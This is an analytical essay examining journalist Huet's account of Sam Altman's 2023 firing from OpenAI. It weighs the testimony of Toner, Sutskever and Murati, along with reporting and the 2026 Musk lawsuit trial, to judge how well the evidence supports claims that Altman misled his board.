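In Part 5 of *Foundering*, Huet begins her account of the firing with a paper that Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher on OpenAI's board, co-wrote in October 2023. The paper briefly compared OpenAI unfavorably with its rival Anthropic. Huet thinks the passage was fairly harmless, but it upset Altman, who began asking other directors, one at a time, to help vote Toner off the board. Huet reports that he would tell one director that another agreed with him, sometimes falsely. A source told her that Altman claimed one director had said Toner had "obviously got to go", when that director was on Toner's side.

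An OpenAI spokesperson told Huet that Altman remembers these conversations very differently. The company didn't answer her list of questions about the episode.

*An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show*, a blog post that checks Toner's claims one by one, collects newspapers' stronger and weaker accounts of the alleged lie. The New York Times's sources said Altman told directors that Tasha McCauley, another board member, wanted Toner removed, which McCauley called "absolutely false". The Wall Street Journal's sources said only that he "left a misleading perception" of a director's view. Some of the opposition to Toner was real. Ilya Sutskever, then a director and OpenAI's chief scientist, later testified that he had discussed her removal with Altman and had supported it at least once.

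### Five days in November

Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, fired Altman on a video call at noon on Friday, November 17. Altman was in Las Vegas, hoping to watch a Formula One race. The directors hadn't invited Greg Brockman, the board's sixth member and Altman's closest ally. They called Brockman a few minutes later to say he was off the board too, and he resigned from the company that day. Microsoft heard about the decision only minutes before Altman did.

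The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. On Sunday night it replaced her with Emmett Shear, who had been in Altman's Y Combinator batch in 2005. By then investors and employees were pressing for Altman's return, and Microsoft was offering jobs to him, Brockman and anyone at OpenAI who wanted to follow them.

Early on Monday, employees drafted a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. Almost all of the nearly 800 staff signed it, including Sutskever, who said he deeply regretted his part in the firing. Huet points out that OpenAI had been arranging for employees to sell some of their shares, and that the sale was at risk if Altman didn't return. By Tuesday night Altman was chief executive again. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed.

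Reid Hoffman, who had left the board earlier that year, blames the directors. He told Huet that three of the four had no real experience on other boards, and that a competent board doesn't exclude the member who is likely to disagree. Huet notes that a few had served on other boards. Hoffman then clarified that he meant the boards of fast-growing technology companies.

### Huet's examples of slipperiness

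Huet ends the series by calling Altman "slippery" and saying that "you cannot be sure that he actually means it" when he tells you something. Her main example is what he has said about being fired. At a staff meeting in 2019, Altman pressed Hoffman to say he would fire Altman if he did the job badly. In 2023, Altman told audiences that the board could fire him and that this was important. When it did fire him, he returned within a week, and in January 2024 he added that a board with that power "has got to have some accountability too".

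This criticism is fair but mild. Altman had said that the board should be able to fire him, but he had not said that he would go quietly or agree with its reasons. He also says he had started thinking about what to do next and considered returning only after some directors called him the following morning.

Huet's next example is Altman's promise of openness. He said in 2023 that people deserve "basically as much time asking questions as they want". In later interviews he deflected questions about where Sutskever was, and when a Bloomberg journalist asked another OpenAI executive about the five days, Altman cut in to ask whether they really wanted to spend their time on "the soap opera". Huet also cites the actress Scarlett Johansson, who said that she refused Altman's request to voice ChatGPT and that OpenAI then released a voice that even her family and close friends confused with hers.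 This is the most troubling of the examples if OpenAI meant to imitate her, but much less so otherwise.

Huet also points to OpenAI's retreat from its promises as a nonprofit. When the nonprofit's board tried to use its power, board members lost their seats. Finally, she observes that Altman favors giving people money without conditions but set conditions on financial help to his sister.

These examples all date from Altman's time running OpenAI, not from Loopt or his management of Y Combinator. Most are public statements that he later qualified or didn't live up to, whereas the board had accused him of misleading its members in private. A chief executive can be evasive in public and still tell his directors the truth, so Huet's examples support her word "slippery" better than they support the board's decision.

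Part 5 connects Altman's earlier career with the 2023 crisis mostly through his pattern of alliances with powerful people and through testimony about his character. He returned because powerful people, especially Microsoft, wanted him back. The parallel with Loopt is closer than Huet draws. Loopt's investors at Sequoia supported Altman when the startup's board decided to keep him, and The Information reported that Sequoia also tried to get him reinstated at OpenAI.

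Geoffrey Irving, a researcher who had worked for Altman at OpenAI for two years, posted after the firing that Altman was always nice to him but lied to him on various occasions, and was deceptive and manipulative to others. Unlike most critics, Irving used his name, but he gave no examples and didn't respond when Huet's team asked him to clarify. Toner says in a clip that people were scared to go against Altman because they had seen him retaliate against critics. Someone who knows Altman told Huet that he wants to be "world emperor", but that is weak evidence about whether he is honest.

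### Toner's precedents

The clip of Toner comes from a longer 2024 interview, The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation*, which appeared a month before Part 5. Huet's excerpt ends just before Toner herself makes the connection to Altman's earlier career. "This actually isn't a new problem for Sam," Toner says, adding that Y Combinator had "actually fired" him and hushed it up, and that Loopt's management team twice asked its board to fire him for "deceptive and chaotic behavior". She concludes that he doesn't have "a glowing trail of references" and that the trouble at OpenAI was not specific to the personalities on its board.

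She went somewhat further than her sources. She referred to Loopt's management team, while the Journal had described a group of senior employees. The Journal had also quoted Paul Graham's view that "fired" was the wrong word for Altman's departure from Y Combinator, a point he repeated publicly two days after her interview. Huet left the passage out, which was more careful, whatever her reason.

Toner also gave the interviewer a different order of events from the one Part 5 suggests. She called the story about her paper "way overplayed", because the directors were already talking seriously about firing Altman when it happened. Her other examples were these:

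- The board learned about ChatGPT's release from Twitter.
- Altman hadn't told the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund, while claiming to have no financial interest in the company.
- He gave the board inaccurate information, more than once, about OpenAI's few formal safety processes.

Toner's first claim is true but may not be serious. Altman has replied that the underlying model had been available for about eight months and that nobody expected the chatbot to be such a success. OpenAI says it put the fund in his name because that was quickest, and that he had no financial interest in it. The claim about safety processes would matter most to a board with OpenAI's mission, but Toner gave no details.

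### The argument from the past

Toner's reasoning can be written out as four claims:

1. Colleagues complained about Altman at Loopt, at Y Combinator and at OpenAI.
2. They reached their views independently.
3. They were complaining about the same trait.
4. That trait is why OpenAI's board fired him.

If all four are true, it becomes hard to dismiss the firing as a misunderstanding between one chief executive and a few inexperienced directors.

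### Complaints at three organizations

There is little doubt that people complained, since even Graham accepts that some of Y Combinator's partners were unhappy.

It is less clear how unusual this is. Founders and their senior staff often fall out. The *Evaluation* guesses that a journalist could find at least five employees at almost any large American company who would say anonymously that their chief executive is manipulative. Graham made a similar point during the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, writing that Altman is "not qualitatively different from other powerful people" in Silicon Valley (The Ringer, 2026).

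Altman's critics did more than complain to journalists. Loopt's employees went to their board twice, and OpenAI's board removed him. Ronan Farrow, who investigated Altman for The New Yorker with Andrew Marantz, says in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI* that he had never worked on a story quite like it, and that most of their sources felt they couldn't rely on what Altman told them. But they interviewed more than a hundred people, and very few executives have had that much scrutiny. Nobody has made the same inquiries about a dozen other founders for comparison.

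### How independent the witnesses are

Toner attributes both stories about Altman's past to reporting that came out after the firing, so her account doesn't independently confirm them. But a version of the Y Combinator story had reached the board before the vote, although the public didn't learn how until 2025.

In a deposition for Musk's lawsuit that October, Sutskever testified that he had sent Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo a 52-page memo at their request, in a disappearing email (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). On the first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". On the next, he wrote that "Sam was pushed out from YC for similar behaviors", and listed creating chaos, starting lots of new projects and pitting people against each other.

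Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive. He never asked Lightcap whether it was right. Most or all of the memo's screenshots also came from Murati, and Sutskever didn't speak to the other people the memo named as witnesses. When OpenAI's lawyer asked him why not, he said, "It didn't occur to me." He added that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

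The directors had what looked like a precedent from Altman's last job, but it was an unchecked, thirdhand remark. Toner, Sutskever and the memo therefore shouldn't count as three separate sources on Y Combinator. The remark may also have made the directors more willing to believe the rest of what they heard.

The accounts are still partly independent. Loopt's employees complained years before OpenAI existed, so they can't have been copying anyone there, though they told the Journal about it only after the firing. Irving relied on his own experience. Sutskever also had firsthand experience. He testified that Altman told him and a colleague, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would run. He now runs a competing AI company, but he also has a stake in OpenAI and believes it is probably paying his legal fees, so it isn't obvious that he gains from making Altman look bad.

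In 2024 Murati's lawyer denied that she had tried to get Altman fired or supported the board's actions. She has since given her own testimony. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that at the trial in May 2026 the court played a recording in which she complained of Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". As an example, she said Altman had told her something about the safety review of a new model, but when she checked it with Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, his account didn't match. Asked whether Altman had told her the truth, she said no. This is much better evidence than anything reported about Loopt, because it includes a statement, the person who heard it and an attempt to check it.

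Toner's remark about fear suggests that other witnesses may have kept quiet, and the trial gave her some support. According to DW, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo cited seven former OpenAI officials who had said Altman wasn't trustworthy. But Musk's side chose which testimony to emphasize, and people who have left a company are more likely to criticize it.

### Whether they describe the same trait

Toner, Murati and Sutskever made fairly consistent complaints about Altman at OpenAI, all describing a man who told different people incompatible things. Farrow similarly theorizes that Altman works out what the other person wants and says he wants it too. Altman told Farrow and Marantz that he is averse to conflict, that he had been a people pleaser, and that he has changed over time.

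Graham remembers Altman assuring him that Y Combinator's partners were all happy, which also fits this theory, since a conflict-averse person tells his boss that kind of thing. Loopt is harder to fit to the theory, because former employees there spoke of exaggeration and deception, but nobody has described Altman telling two colleagues opposite things.

The clearest recurring complaint from Altman's earlier jobs is that he took on too much. Loopt's staff objected to his side projects, Y Combinator's leaders thought he was spread too thin, and Sutskever also mentioned "lots of new projects" in his memo. This habit could make anyone a frustrating manager, but OpenAI's board didn't fire him for it.

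### Why the board fired him

The evidence about the board's motive is fairly good. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that Toner testified there was "no single cause" but a pattern involving Altman's "honesty and candor" and his resistance to oversight. After Altman's return, OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and concluded that the board's public statement accurately described its reasons. They attributed the firing to a loss of trust, not to worries about product safety, finances or the pace of development.

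The lawyers also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI published only a summary of their findings, so outsiders can't tell what they thought of particular accusations. Even if the board sincerely lost trust in Altman, it could have been wrong to do so.

Sutskever may have had other reasons. Bloomberg News reported that Altman had reduced Sutskever's role in October 2023, though Sutskever's doubts began earlier. Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal in March 2025 that Sutskever had been waiting for the board to change enough that Altman could be replaced. Sutskever confirmed this under oath and said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He needed a majority that was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which he got after several directors left in quick succession. Hagey also wrote that he had expected employees to cheer, but he said he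 had expected them not to feel strongly either way.

Altman's pattern of alliances best explains this part of the crisis. His critics could act only when he had fewer allies on the board, and they failed because he still had many outside it.

That support is also an argument against the board. Over 95% of the staff signed a letter asking for Altman back, and the new board, which still included D'Angelo, expressed full confidence in him after the investigation. Toner replies that the staff were told (wrongly, in her view) that the only alternative was the company's destruction, and that some were afraid of Altman or stood to make a lot of money from the share sale. Sutskever testified that he changed sides to try to save the company from destruction. The letter is therefore good evidence that employees wanted OpenAI to survive with Altman in charge, but weak evidence about what he told the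 directors, since most employees weren't there.

Hoffman's criticism of the board has held up better than one might expect, since Sutskever now agrees with much of it. He testified that the process was "rushed" because the board was "inexperienced". WilmerHale's lawyers likewise found that the directors acted without a full inquiry and gave Altman no chance to respond. The directors' defense is that Altman would have stopped them if he had known. Sutskever said Altman would have found a way to make the discussions "disappear", and the five days after the firing suggest that this fear wasn't paranoid. But the directors could have checked the memo's secondhand claims without telling Altman. Inexperience can explain why they handled the firing so badly, but not why they wanted it, since a more experienced board might have had the same doubts and investigated them first.

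Farrow and Marantz examined Sutskever's memos for their 2026 article and found no single decisive piece of evidence. Marantz describes small incidents that together persuaded people like Sutskever that Altman shouldn't control such a powerful technology. Whether the incidents justify that conclusion depends on how much honesty one thinks the job requires. At an ordinary software company, several of them would probably count as bad management.

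### Altman's answers under oath

Musk sued Altman and OpenAI, accusing them of betraying the company's nonprofit mission, and Molo spent much of his cross-examination on Altman's honesty. According to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, Molo began by asking Altman whether he was completely trustworthy, and Altman replied, "I believe so." ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* quotes Altman as saying of the firing that there were "misunderstandings" and that "I was not trying to deceive the board". KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that the jury sided with OpenAI and Altman and that Musk said he would appeal. The jurors were deciding Musk's claims about the nonprofit and did not have to decide whether the board had been right to fire Altman.

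According to a courtroom report, *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids*, Molo raised an allegation that Altman had lied about Loopt's daily user numbers. The allegation is more specific than the earlier complaints about deception at the startup, but a hostile lawyer's question is not evidence that Altman lied.

In 2023 a senator asked Altman whether he made a lot of money. Altman answered that he was paid enough for health insurance and had "no equity in OpenAI". He didn't mention his indirect stake through Y Combinator, an omission Gary Marcus complained about that year. Altman acknowledged the stake at the trial, Tech Brew reports. Altman's lawyers complained afterwards of "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations", but he had confirmed this one himself. In his defense, the senator had asked the question casually.
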